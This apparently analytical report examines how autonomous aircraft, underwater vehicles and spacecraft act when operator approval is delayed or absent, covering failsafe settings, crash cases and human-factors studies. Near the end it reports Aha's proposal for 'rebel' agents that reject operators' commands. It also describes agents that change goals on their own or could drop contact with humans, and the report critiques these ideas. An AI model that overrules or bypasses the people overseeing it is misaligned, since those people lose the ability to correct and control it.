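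These results cannot be attributed to the default alone. An operator who did nothing missed the target at the lower levels but allowed the strike at the highest level. The highest level also automated arming and firing, which changed the operator's task and workload. To isolate the default, the researchers would have needed a level at which the aircraft proposed each strike and waited for approval. This is level 5 of the Sheridan scale, which they left out because they considered it similar to level 6.

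They compare Ruff's consent condition with their own "active" level, which performed worst, but that level's poor results are weak evidence about consent to a strike. At that level, the computer pointed out busy periods and recommended postponing attacks. Operators became absorbed in requesting later deadlines and neglected their other aircraft.

An operator with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. The study used a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may stop something that would have resolved itself, while one who waits to be sure has less time to act. An operator watching a countdown knows how much time is left but still has to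 judge whether the proposal is bad.

### Which rule people prefer

According to Reynolds, earlier work by Olson and Sarter (1998) found that airline pilots preferred consent because it left them in control, but favoured exception when workload, complexity or time pressure was high. In the 2001 experiment, pilots under time pressure were worse at noticing conflicts. They would therefore favour letting the machine act unless they objected in conditions where they were less likely to catch its mistakes.

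Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which participants could change the level of automation for checking images whenever they liked. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, where they had to respond only to veto a recommendation. Less extraverted people chose a level that required their consent. Preferences therefore seem to vary between people as well as between situations, and they are a poor guide to which rule is safer.

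In related experiments with the same kind of task, software rather than the participant changed the level of automation, raising it when the participant's performance slipped. Performance improved, and participants preferred this to a fixed level. But increases outnumbered reductions, apparently because people did well with more automation and so seldom met the conditions for lowering it. The researchers then made those conditions easier to meet. If the highest level is a veto, as it was when participants chose the level themselves, such a system can move an operator from consent to veto because the operator is struggling.

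A further experiment with 24 people compared matching the level to performance with changing it by the clock, and performance did not differ significantly. It is therefore unclear whether the matching itself helped. The changes may have helped by keeping people alert.

### Volunteers who stay at the screen

Participants in these studies knew that proposals were coming and had little else to do. Reynolds also paid each student $15 and offered $100 to the best performer, and participants often said that the prize or the competition kept them attentive. Wasson offered a $20 prize for the same missions, and those participants were slower and less accurate. Reynolds suggests that the larger prize may explain the difference in speed, although the two studies also recruited different kinds of participants.

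The sessions were also short. Ruff's group, in Vincenzi's volume, expected that people might leave more to the automation in longer trials, when their attention would be more likely to lapse. A 16-minute trial cannot show how people behave near the end of a night shift, or how they treat a proposal that follows hundreds of good ones.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests an approval gate for software that controls physical machines. The researchers simulated the human operator by drawing approvals at random. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the gate all of those requests went ahead. This confirms that the software holds unapproved high-risk requests by default. The test doesn't show whether a person would answer in time or approve the right requests, and the researchers leave human judgement to a later user study.

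The difference between the two rules would be far larger with an absent operator than it was in Reynolds's experiment. Suppose his participants had been away from the screen for a random half of the images and had performed as before on the rest. Under the veto rule, the software would have processed the unattended half with its usual 20% error rate, and about 12% of all images would have been wrong. Under the consent rule, only about 2% would have been wrong, but half of the images would still have been waiting for an answer.

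## Unmanned aircraft that lose their control link

The pilot of an unmanned aircraft controls it from the ground over a radio or satellite link. If that link fails in flight, which is called a lost link, the aircraft can no longer receive instructions. After a set time without contact, it usually abandons its mission and switches to a fallback goal chosen before take-off, most often returning to base.

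This is a goal change by the definition used for the survey vehicle, because an aircraft that was photographing a pipeline is now flying home. The aircraft makes no request that could go unanswered. The operator has given advance authorisation, which is approval before the mission for a change that the aircraft may later make without asking. Unlike under a veto rule, the consent already exists, and the silence only determines when the aircraft acts on it.

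In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often has to agree to the plan as well. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes how operators settled their lost-link procedures with the FAA separately for each aircraft and mission, as part of getting permission to fly in civil airspace.

### From silence to landing

The lost-link procedure starts when an expected message fails to arrive. The ground station, a computer running the mission software, regularly sends the aircraft a short signal called a heartbeat, and the autopilot counts the seconds since the last one. If the pilot is steering with a hand controller, the autopilot instead checks for a gap in the stream of stick positions.

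The link can also fail in only one direction. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink carries its position and condition back. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) cites an FAA notice that counts the loss of either one as a lost link. Yet an aircraft that has lost only its downlink still receives every heartbeat. According to *Plane Failsafe Function*, ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, has an optional setting that lets the aircraft also react when its own radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing.

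According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, certain cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions after they lose contact, so the autopilot cannot detect the loss. A timeout does not help in that case, because it starts only when a loss is detected.

After detecting a gap, the autopilot waits, because many links drop out briefly and recover. The longer the silence lasts, the less likely it is to be a brief dropout, which is one of the conditions under which a finite timeout made sense for the office agent Friday. How long the autopilot should wait depends on what the aircraft does in the meantime. An aircraft on a planned route can carry on for a while, but one that a pilot was steering by hand keeps following the last stick input.

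In controlled airspace, the aircraft may then switch its transponder, which identifies it to radar, to code 7400. This code marks a lost link on the controller's screen. According to Thompson and colleagues' source, only some aircraft do this automatically.

The aircraft then follows its programmed procedure, which may be to circle, continue along its flight plan or return home while the pilot tries to reconnect. Circling can help because it changes the direction the antenna faces. Returning home also helps, because a pilot who has lost a long-range link may regain control over a direct radio link once the aircraft is close enough.

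If contact never returns, the aircraft normally lands itself. The most drastic alternative is flight termination. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that in PX4, another open-source autopilot, this turns off all the flight controllers and moves the outputs to preset positions, which can release a parachute. The fallback goal may need its own fallback, because an aircraft cannot fly home if its position is unknown. ArduPilot's software for helicopters and multicopters therefore lands the aircraft on the spot if it has no usable GPS position.

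### What PX4 and ArduPilot do

PX4 and ArduPilot both call an automatic response to a fault a failsafe, and both monitor the hand controller and the ground station separately. The table combines default timings from PX4's *Parameter Reference* and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* with behaviour described in the projects' other guides. ArduPilot has separate versions for aeroplanes (Plane) and helicopters and multicopters (Copter).

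| Software and link | Silence before it reacts | What it does first | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4, hand controller | 0.5 seconds | Holds position for 5 seconds | Takes the action the owner selected |
| PX4, ground station | 10 seconds | Holds position for 5 seconds | Takes the action the owner selected |
| ArduPilot Copter, ground station | 5 seconds | Takes the action the owner selected | Stays in that mode |
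| ArduPilot Plane, hand controller | Adjustable | Circles | Returns to launch if the silence lasts |

A PX4 aircraft that loses its link to the ground station continues its mission for ten seconds, hovers or circles for five, and then starts the selected action. At 20 metres per second, it would fly 200 metres before reacting. The timeout for the hand controller is much shorter because the aircraft keeps following an old stick position until the timeout expires.

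The five-second hold gives the pilot time to veto the coming action by selecting another flight mode, although moving the sticks has no effect until the hold ends. A veto may still be possible after one link fails, because a pilot who has lost the ground station may still have a working hand controller, or the other way round. If both links stay down, the hold only delays the fallback. Even with a working link, five seconds is not long for a pilot who was looking elsewhere.

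Owners can change nearly all of this. In PX4, they can set the aircraft to ignore the loss, hold, return, land, stop its motors or terminate the flight. If two failsafes trigger different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. For example, an aircraft set to return when it loses the hand controller and to land when it loses the ground station will land if it loses both.

Both programs also let an aircraft on an automatic mission continue after it loses the link. Owners therefore have to choose whether the aircraft will, by default, continue its mission or stop and wait.

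PX4 also has an option for manual flight that switches the aircraft to hovering or circling as if the pilot had commanded it, with no failsafe alarm. The option is meant for cases where such a switch is expected, such as when one ground station runs several drones. Without the alarm, it is harder for the pilot to tell an automatic hold from one he or she ordered.

Some of ArduPilot's failsafe rules could surprise an owner. In Copter, the ground-station failsafe stays inactive, whatever the settings, if no ground station has ever connected. If its setting is invalid, such as an accidental 99, that failsafe makes the aircraft return home, but the same mistake in the hand-controller failsafe makes it land where it is.

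The two versions of ArduPilot also handle a late reply differently. When the link comes back, Copter stays in its failsafe mode, and the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back to resume the earlier mode. Plane resumes its earlier mode if contact returns during the initial circling, but not once it has begun the longer-term action. Plane's distinction seems sensible because an aircraft that has only circled has lost little and can resume its mission, while one that has been flying home for several minutes may no longer have enough battery to do so.

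Aircraft makers also choose their own delays. The factory setting in DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* is to return after 60 seconds without telemetry. PX4 suggests a longer delay before the failsafe action on long-range flights, so that patchy reception doesn't trigger it immediately, and it waits 120 seconds on inherently slow links. A longer wait means fewer abandoned missions but more time with nobody supervising the aircraft.

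### A delivery drone with two defaults

A drone's default response to a lost control link can depend on the stage of the flight. Lamprecht's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Connectivity* (RPIC stands for "remote pilot in command") describes a delivery drone that responds differently on the way out and on the way back. The document is an archived draft of product documentation, so it shows what the drone's designers planned and may not match any drone now flying.

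On the inbound leg, the drone continues its planned mission, which is to return home and land. Most designers would pick that goal as a fallback anyway, so no change is needed. On the outbound leg, the drone holds above the delivery location, without continuing the delivery or going home, until its low-battery failsafe takes over. The document gives no reason for this, but holding leaves the delivery possible if the pilot reconnects soon.

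The battery acts as a second timeout. The drone has no fixed limit on how long it will hold, but it must stop waiting when its charge falls to a certain level. Meanwhile, the pilot notes the drone's last known location and tries to reconnect. If that succeeds within 45 seconds, the mission continues. Otherwise the pilot opens the mission console on a tablet with its own mobile connection and orders the drone home. The drone's default behavior therefore only has to be safe until the pilot can reach it another way, which is an easier requirement than choosing the right goal for the rest of the flight.

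### Fallbacks that failed

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. They had programmed it to return to base if that happened. Instead, FlightGlobal reported, it flew northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It was then about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control through another ground station about 20 minutes after losing contact.

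The helicopter was programmed to return to base, which was a good fallback, but it did not do so. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted flights and wrote a software change. By then, the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since late 2006 and, according to a Navy spokesman, had never had a similar incident.

An Army Shadow flew much further after losing its link. Soldiers launched the 450-pound surveillance aircraft from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017 and lost their link to it soon afterward. The Army searched near the launch site, found nothing and concluded that the aircraft had probably broken up nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree near Denver. Stars and Stripes put the flight at about 630 miles, essentially all of it outside the Army's control.

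The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point when the link fails. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for unmanned systems, told the newspaper that because the aircraft did not return, this programming may have failed and the Shadow may have kept flying on its last heading. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not explain why radar showed the Shadow flying east and then turning sharply north after it crossed into New Mexico. The Army was still investigating when the newspaper published its account, so the Shadow is a probable case of a fallback that did not run. In the Fire Scout's case, the Navy confirmed the fault.

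A Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 while US Customs and Border Protection was using it to patrol the border. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the pilot's console locked up and he moved control to the console beside it. The checklist required him to match the positions of the levers first, but he did not. One lever on the second console had been adjusting the camera and now controlled the fuel. It was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped.

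The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He deliberately cut the link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact returned. The aircraft had no engine power, so it could not climb. It descended until terrain blocked the radio signal, and the crew never regained contact. The pilot had treated the procedure as a remedy for any problem, but its designers had intended it for a working aircraft that had lost its link.

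A fault that breaks the control link can also prevent the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure. An Air Force MQ-1B Predator crashed in August 2017 after its crew permanently lost the ability to monitor or control it. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B PREDATOR ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* gives the most likely cause as the failure of the primary control module, a critical part of the flight controls. An aircraft with that fault may be unable to fly any procedure.

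A fallback can also run exactly as its owner configured it and still destroy the aircraft. In *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, a post on PX4's user forum, the builder of a heavy 7.5-kilogram aeroplane describes a crash during an automatic mission. He had set it to circle if it lost the ground station. When the link failed, the autopilot cut the throttle to zero as it entered the circle, and the aeroplane lost speed in the turn and stalled. He proposed letting the aircraft continue its mission after a lost link and setting a minimum throttle of 15%. This is one person's diagnosis of his own crash, but it illustrates how circling, a mild response for many aircraft, can be a dangerous default for one like his.

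An owner can find a badly chosen default by reading the settings and considering the particular aircraft and flight. Reading the settings would not have revealed the Fire Scout's fault, because the setting was right. To find a fallback that does not run, someone has to break the link in a test. ArduPilot's instructions include a bench test in which the owner removes the propellers, raises the throttle, switches off the hand controller and checks that the flight mode changes. PX4 offers a simulation of its failsafe logic. Either could miss a fault that appears only after 75 minutes in the air.

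ArduPilot also warns against having the receiver select the return mode when it loses its signal. The autopilot then receives what appears to be an ordinary command and doesn't detect that the link is down. Suppose a distant aircraft is low on battery and its battery failsafe has begun an emergency landing. If it then drops out of radio range, the receiver's command cancels the landing, and the aircraft crashes on its way home.

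### Why other people need a predictable default

A lost link also affects the air traffic controller, who must keep other traffic clear of an aircraft that will not respond to instructions. Even if the controller can still talk to the pilot by radio or telephone, the pilot cannot change what the aircraft does.

Earlier FAA research found that controllers cared more about knowing which procedure an aircraft would follow than about what the procedure was. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger et al., 2019) built on this by adding lost-link routes to the kind of published arrival and departure procedures that controllers already use for piloted aircraft. In simulations of traffic near airports, an unmanned aircraft lost its link on departure, on arrival or in cruise. The five pairs of controllers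 who handled the traffic rated the procedures as effective. The researchers concluded that airports might need different routes, for example with or without a holding turn before the return to base, but that each airport should keep its own routes consistent.

Their companion experiment measured how much warning controllers need at high altitude. Ten working controllers each handled 14 half-hour scenarios in a simplified sector of Californian airspace. In 12 of the scenarios, an unmanned aircraft changed its transponder code to 7400 and later turned onto a new route. Depending on the scenario, the controller learned the route one or four minutes after the code change, and the aircraft turned two or four minutes after that. The researchers also varied whether the route came on paper, through the controller's computer, or from the pilot by voice.

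Controllers could tolerate waiting four minutes for the route but preferred one minute. They wanted at least four more minutes before the aircraft turned. When they had only two, many did not enter the new route into the computer before the turn began. That entry automatically notifies the controllers of neighbouring sectors. Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that. The simulated jet cruised at 330 knots, so it would cover 22 nautical miles in those four minutes.

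The controllers strongly preferred to get the route by computer. On a ten-point scale, they rated the overall safety of operations at an average of 9.4 with the computer, 8.7 with paper and 7.7 with the pilot's voice. Radio contact with the pilot survived only in the voice scenarios, so the design does not completely separate the effect of radio contact from the effect of how the route was delivered. The ratings are also opinions, and aircraft came too close to one another only three times in the experiment, never because of the aircraft with the lost link. Participants knew the timings before each scenario began, which controllers might not in real life.

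The researchers considered having the aircraft turn when a timer ran out, but chose a named point on its existing route. A timer makes the place of the turn uncertain, so the controller may have to correct the new route several times, whereas the controller can enter a named point once. People who have to stay out of the aircraft's way can plan better around a place than a time, although a timeout in seconds is the obvious choice for someone programming an autopilot.

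Fern and colleagues found less reason for concern. They had 12 retired controllers manage busy simulated traffic approaching Los Angeles that included one unmanned aircraft. In some runs the aircraft lost its link and then turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its course and returned to its planned altitude. Other runs had an emergency landing or no problem. The controllers lost the required separation between aircraft an average of 0.6 times per run, ranging from 0.46 with the emergency landing to 0.83 with the one-minute return. The differences in separation losses, workload and efficiency were not statistically significant.

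The choice of procedure may still matter. With 12 people and so few losses of separation, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and the highest rate came with the quickest turn back. The participants had also heard beforehand that unmanned aircraft might return to base or continue on course, and in each contingency the pilot contacted them with a scripted explanation. The results suggest that experienced controllers can handle one lost link when somebody tells them what is happening. The Fire Scout's operators could not have given such an explanation, because they expected the aircraft to return.

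Predictability is a strong argument for giving the aircraft a fixed fallback goal instead of letting it choose one. An operator can publish a fixed route before the flight, so controllers can clear the way. Goal-reasoning software might detect that the weather at base has worsened and select a better landing place, but a controller who has never seen that proposal cannot clear the way for it. However, the fixed route may be a poor one on the day, as it was for the Predator B.

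When the FAA ran its two experiments, US rules did little to make lost-link behaviour predictable. Part 107, a general rule, covered drones under 55 pounds flying by day, within the pilot's sight and no higher than 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace. Most other flights needed individual approval. The certificates that public agencies had to obtain followed no standard format, so a certificate might not include a lost-link plan, or a controller might not find it in time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drones flying beyond their pilots' sight at up to 400 feet, which would replace much of this case-by-case approval.

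## Underwater vehicles that cannot ask in time

A submerged vehicle is out of contact for much of a normal mission, whereas for an aircraft, losing the control link is a fault. Aha notes that an underwater vehicle can be out of contact for weeks, so its designers have to decide in advance what it may do without an answer.

### What it costs to ask

Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that an ordinary radio signal fades within about a metre. Very low frequencies reach tens of metres down, and navies use them to send short orders to submarines, but a small vehicle could not carry a transmitter big enough to reply. Sound travels much further. An acoustic modem, which sends data as sound, can typically reach a ship a few kilometres away, but it is slow, and echoes and noise corrupt some messages.

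Otherwise the vehicle has to surface and use radio or a satellite, which takes time and energy and interrupts the survey. At the surface it also drifts with the current, may be in the way of ships, and is easier for an enemy to find.

Suppose the survey vehicle is 200 metres down and 3 kilometres from its ship, with a modem that sends 1,000 bits a second. Sound covers the distance in two seconds. A 100-byte request takes 0.8 seconds to send, and a one-word reply takes about two seconds to come back, so the exchange takes about five seconds plus the time the crew takes to decide.

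If the vehicle is 200 metres down and rises and sinks at half a metre a second, the trip to the surface and back takes 800 seconds. APL-UW's *Parameter Reference Manual* (2021) for the Seaglider vehicle puts the overhead of a satellite session at about two minutes, which brings the total to roughly 15 minutes. If the crew need an hour to decide, the vehicle must either wait at the surface or make the trip twice.

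The modem loses its advantage if the crew want to see the object before they decide. A 100-kilobyte sonar image would take more than 13 minutes to send as sound, while a radio link at the surface could carry it in seconds. An operator who approves goal changes over a modem will therefore often have to decide from a short description.

### The Navy vehicle that retreated

At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Wilson, McMahon and colleagues installed a goal-reasoning agent on an Iver2, a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle with a top speed of about two metres a second (*Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, 2018). Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues knew of no earlier underwater vehicle that had run this kind of agent (*Special Issue on Goal Reasoning*, 2018).

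The trials Aha describes took place in Chesapeake Bay. The group gave the vehicle three goals: to reach a starting point, survey an area as if looking for mines, and return to where it was launched. The group had good reason to include the last goal, since the Navy had lost four underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, in a 2010 exercise and found them only after an intense search.

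During the survey, a simulated sonar detected a simulated surface vessel. In every trial, the agent registered engine noise that its plan had not predicted and attributed the noise to a vessel within range. Noise alone did not lead to a new goal, so the vehicle continued the survey.

In the hostile trials, the vessel also sent out sonar pings, as if it were hunting for the vehicle. The agent concluded that a hostile vessel was nearby and formed a new goal of reaching a "safe point". Because this was now its highest-priority goal, the agent planned for it and left the survey. The vehicle circled at the safe point until the pinging stopped, and then the agent resumed the survey. The agent had changed its goal twice but had only suspended the survey.

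The agent did not ask anyone before either change, and Aha's account of the system includes no approval step. But the group had already decided that retreating was the right response to pings, and had written a rule that produced this goal. Since the same people had assigned the survey, the rule amounts to advance authorisation. If the Navy gave such a vehicle to a separate crew, the retreat would be authorised only if that crew knew about the rule and had accepted it.

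The group checked whether the agent detected the vessel, explained it correctly and formed the right goal. The agent did all three in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water. The vessel was hostile in three of the water trials. Six successes are limited evidence, because an agent that handled only 61% of such trials correctly would still have about a 5% chance of getting six in a row right. An agent that handled 89% correctly would have about the same chance of getting 25 in a row right.

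The conditions were also easy. The simulated sonar data was already labelled as engine noise or active pings, so the agent never had to tell a hostile ship's sonar from a fishing boat's echo sounder. That may be the hardest part of the decision, and a human might help with it. The vehicle also stayed at the surface or 0.75 metres below it, so the trials did not reproduce the isolation that is supposed to make such an agent necessary. Wilson and colleagues call the work preliminary and the scenario notional.

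### Choosing goals within a budget

The agent in the bay picked one goal at a time and did not check whether a retreat would leave enough power to finish the survey. Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, tried to fix this with an agent that chooses a whole sequence of goals. The operator supplies a list of possible tasks, each with a reward, and sets budgets for costs such as time and risk. From the full list T, the agent looks for a selection T′ and an order that will

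maximise Σ r(T′ᵢ), subject to Σ cₖ(T′ᵢ) < Bₖ for every cost k

where r is the reward for a task, cₖ is its cost of kind k, including the cost of getting there, and Bₖ is the budget for that cost. The costs change with time, because a route that is safe now may cross a ferry's path in ten minutes.

This authorises more in advance than a rule about pings does. The operator approves a list of tasks and some limits, and the agent may then add, drop or reorder tasks without asking. One optional task was to surface and relay a message to the operators, so an agent built this way could leave out contact with a human if it used the time for other tasks.

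Wilson and Aha tested the idea only in simulation. Two vehicles had four hours to survey three areas of Boston Harbor for mine-like objects while two vessels moved on the surface. A vehicle gained no risk points from a vessel 150 metres away, but the rate rose steadily to 100 points a second as the distance fell to zero. The risk budget was 1,000 points, so a vessel 75 metres away would use all of it in 20 seconds.

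The experiments compared four versions of the goal-changing agent with two simpler agents. One simpler agent kept to its initial plan, and the other could replan its route but not change its goals or their order. Averaged over five runs, the agent that never replanned earned the most reward but exceeded the risk budget. Only one of the four goal-changing agents stayed within the budget on average, and it earned the second-lowest reward of the six agents. It built its plans by inserting randomly chosen tasks where they added the least cost, then tried swapping in the tasks it had left out.

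The freedom to change goals thus brought no general advantage here, although one version used it to avoid danger. The ranking is based on only five runs and could easily change. Three agents also exceeded the risk budget that the operator had set, a more awkward result for anyone relying on advance authorisation. The budget limited the risk that an agent expected when it made a plan, but the vessels kept moving afterwards. The agents replanned at least every three minutes, and a close vessel could use up the whole budget in a fraction of that time.

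The simulation also let the two vehicles communicate continuously and gave them the exact position of every vessel. Wilson and Aha simplified these conditions to test goal selection by itself. Real vehicles would have poorer information and would probably do worse.

### Whether poor contact justifies new goals

Wilson and Aha argue that underwater vehicles should be able to change their own goals because they may have little or no contact with operators for long periods. A good operator who learned of an unexpected situation would sometimes give the vehicle a new goal. If the operator cannot learn of it in time, the vehicle should be able to choose a new goal itself.

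The first part of this argument is right, since an operator cannot respond to a situation nobody has reported. But it only shows that waiting for an answer has drawbacks. A vehicle can avoid waiting by continuing its survey or adopting a fallback goal, and neither requires it to choose a goal of its own. The retreat in Chesapeake Bay did not require much freedom either, because a designer could have programmed an ordinary survey vehicle to go to a safe point whenever it detected pings.

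How much the delay matters depends on the proposed goal. Suppose that inspecting the unknown object would take an hour, which would be wasted if the crew did not want the inspection. Surfacing to ask takes about 15 minutes every time and saves an hour whenever the crew would have refused, so it saves time on average if they would refuse more than about one request in four. Over the five-second acoustic link, asking saves time if they would refuse more than about one in 700. Poor contact is therefore a reason to ask less often, but an operator might still want to be asked about a goal that could damage something or endanger a diver, however slow the link.

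Many discoveries can also wait for the next scheduled contact. In *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021) simulated a vehicle that searches a marine sanctuary off Georgia for places where tagged fish gather. When it finds one, it can make an extra trip to the surface to report it or wait until it next surfaces. Similarly, the survey vehicle could record the wreck's position, finish the survey and ask later. The wreck will still be there when approval comes, but a drifting chemical plume might have moved or dispersed by then.

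The argument is much stronger for the hostile vessel. Surfacing to ask permission to hide would expose the vehicle, and an acoustic message could too. The retreat was also easy to undo, since the vehicle resumed its survey afterwards. These are good reasons to authorise a retreat in advance, but they don't apply to a goal change that is neither urgent nor reversible.

The best argument for letting a vehicle form new goals is the original rationale for goal reasoning, that designers cannot foresee every contingency. But if nobody foresaw a situation, nobody has judged what the vehicle should do in it. Aha accepts that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and says such agents need guarantees of correct behaviour, which are harder to provide when designers cannot predict every situation. A sensible compromise would let the vehicle choose freely among goals that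 use few resources and are reversible, such as moving away or waiting, and require approval for the rest.

Aha also sees a need for "rebel" agents that can object to or even reject a command while the operator is available. An agent might do this because it has information the operator lacks or because someone is in danger. This proposal needs a separate defence, because poor communication cannot justify overruling an operator the vehicle can reach.

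### Gliders that come up when contact lapses

Ocean gliders complete long missions with much simpler rules. A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn that movement into forward travel. It can work for months, surfacing now and then to send data and receive instructions.

Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) shows a mission file for the Slocum, a common type of underwater glider. One instruction brings the glider to the surface if it has had no communication for a while. A separate watchdog timer aborts the mission if nothing resets it for 48,600 seconds (13.5 hours). Surfacing serves the existing mission, and the glider does not propose a new goal but only gives the operator a chance to make changes.

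A log from Rutgers (2025) records such a surfacing off New Jersey on 16 October 2025. The logged reason was "no comms for a while", and the glider displayed a countdown of 322 seconds to its next dive. The operator could resume the mission at once, end it, or add five minutes at the surface. If nobody had responded, the glider would have continued its existing mission. The rule was hold-by-default, even though the countdown resembles a veto window, because silence would have preserved a goal that a person had chosen.

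Someone ordered the glider to resume, so it had the operator's approval to dive. But its main computer timed out while waiting for its science computer to stop recording, and this error aborted the mission. The glider stayed at the surface and returned to its command prompt so that it could report in.

Seaglider's rules offer more choices. According to APL-UW, the pilot, who is the operator here, sets how many dives may pass without a complete exchange of data and what the glider does after that. The main options, some of which the pilot can combine, fall under different defaults:

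| After too many dives without contact | Kind of default |
|---|---|
| Float as high as possible at the surface, to lift the antenna, and keep diving | Hold: keeps its present goal |
| Stay at the surface and call at intervals | Hold: stops and waits |
| Keep diving but try to stay near the present position | Fallback goal |
| Head for an escape point or along a set heading | Fallback goal |

The first option suits cases where the glider's own message is not getting through, and it has little downside if the problem is elsewhere. The manual gives an example that combines it with a stronger response. After one dive without contact, the glider floats higher. After ten, it tries to stay where it is and spends extra time at the surface between dives. A deep dive takes hours, so ten dives could mean several days without contact.

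These rules are easy to predict and test because none of them requires the glider to work out why contact has failed or what its pilot would want. They would not save a glider from a vessel hunting it, but most gliders measure temperature and salinity and are unlikely to need a goal that their pilots did not choose.

### Vehicles under ice

Most of these rules assume that the vehicle can surface. Under sea ice or an ice shelf, it may be unable to, and trying may be its worst option.

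Seaglider has settings for this. One compares the water temperature T with its freezing point Tf, and allows the glider to surface only if

T > Tf + m(i − 1)

where m is a safety margin and i is a number for the ice conditions. With APL-UW's example margin of 0.3°C and an ice number of 3, the water must be more than 0.6°C above freezing. Otherwise the glider treats the cold as a sign that there may be ice overhead. A glider can also end a dive below the surface and start another one from there, which means giving up a chance to communicate in order to stay safe.

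Autosub2, a British research vehicle, disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf in 2005. Fazackerley (2005), in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face*, reported that it got into trouble on its second dive beneath the ice and tried to float up, with 200 metres of ice above it. In open water, a ship could have found it at the surface, but under the shelf it could only have risen until it pressed against the ice.

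Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, found that a technical failure on the vehicle caused the loss. The inquiry could not identify the failure because nobody could recover Autosub2, but it judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. Neither cause involves an unanswered request. If the abort command was the cause, a fallback that is sensible in most of the ocean ran in the wrong place and helped to lose the vehicle.

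A vehicle can fail to float up in open water too. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* describes an earlier trial of the same vehicle on the continental shelf south-west of Britain. Because of a faulty altimeter, it ploughed along the seabed until its nose filled with sediment. It dropped its emergency weight but was still too heavy to rise. The team could still locate it by acoustic tracking.

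The next vehicle in the series, Autosub3, surveyed beneath the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Steve McPhail, who led the team, told The Engineer (*Robo-sub surveys glacier*) that the vehicle had to return to a prearranged rendezvous point, and that there was "no hope of rescue" 60 kilometres in, under 500 metres of ice. A vehicle travelling at two metres a second, the top speed of the Navy's Iver2, would need more than eight hours to get out.

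Returning to a fixed point resembles the return-to-base rule for aircraft, but an aircraft that cannot get home can usually land somewhere else. Under a glacier, the fallback works only if the vehicle has power, steering and a good estimate of its position for the whole way out. A designer might therefore set the vehicle to turn back for a minor fault near the edge of the ice, where the way out is short, and to keep going if the same fault occurs when it is already on its way out. Before Autosub3's campaigns in ice-covered seas, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV Operating in Four Environments*, asked experts to judge the risk of losing it separately for each environment. A vehicle that crosses from open water to ice during one mission likewise needs a different fallback goal in each.

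## Spacecraft that stop hearing from Earth

Spacecraft face both delay, when an answer takes a known time to arrive, and silence, when no answer comes and the spacecraft can't determine why. These problems are easy to confuse.

According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. A rover that asks a question therefore waits 6 to 44 minutes for an answer, even if the operator decides instantly. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. In December 2026, a signal takes just over 48 hours to travel to Voyager 1 and back, and the delay grows by about an hour a year.

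A Mars lander takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground and can't pause, so it has to make every decision itself. A rover can stop and wait for instructions about a rock ahead if the rock is worth the delay. It can't keep driving while it waits, because at four centimetres a second it would travel between 14 and 106 metres before an answer arrived. Voyager 1 has to respond on its own to a failed thruster or a sudden drop in power, but its power supply falls by only about 4 watts a year, so engineers on Earth have time to decide which instrument to switch off next year.

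A useful timeout must also be longer than the signal's round trip. Otherwise, the agent will always follow its default before an answer can arrive. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) describes a timer that turns the spacecraft to face the Sun after certain faults. The team lengthened it from 2 days to 30 to allow for the round trip, a smaller staff and limited antenna time. With the old setting, Voyager 1 would now turn before any answer could reach it.

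### The command-loss timer

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth and triggers a preset response if it runs out. The timer measures only how long the spacecraft has gone without a command, and there is no pending request to change a goal or take an action.

The timer's length varies widely. It is about three days on NASA's two STEREO spacecraft, which observe the Sun. On the Voyagers it was four weeks until the team changed it to six, in October 1995 for Voyager 1 and January 1996 for Voyager 2. Matsumoto says the team tries to send a command every week to reset the timer, often without an antenna free to listen for confirmation. With six weeks, several of these attempts can fail before the timer runs out.

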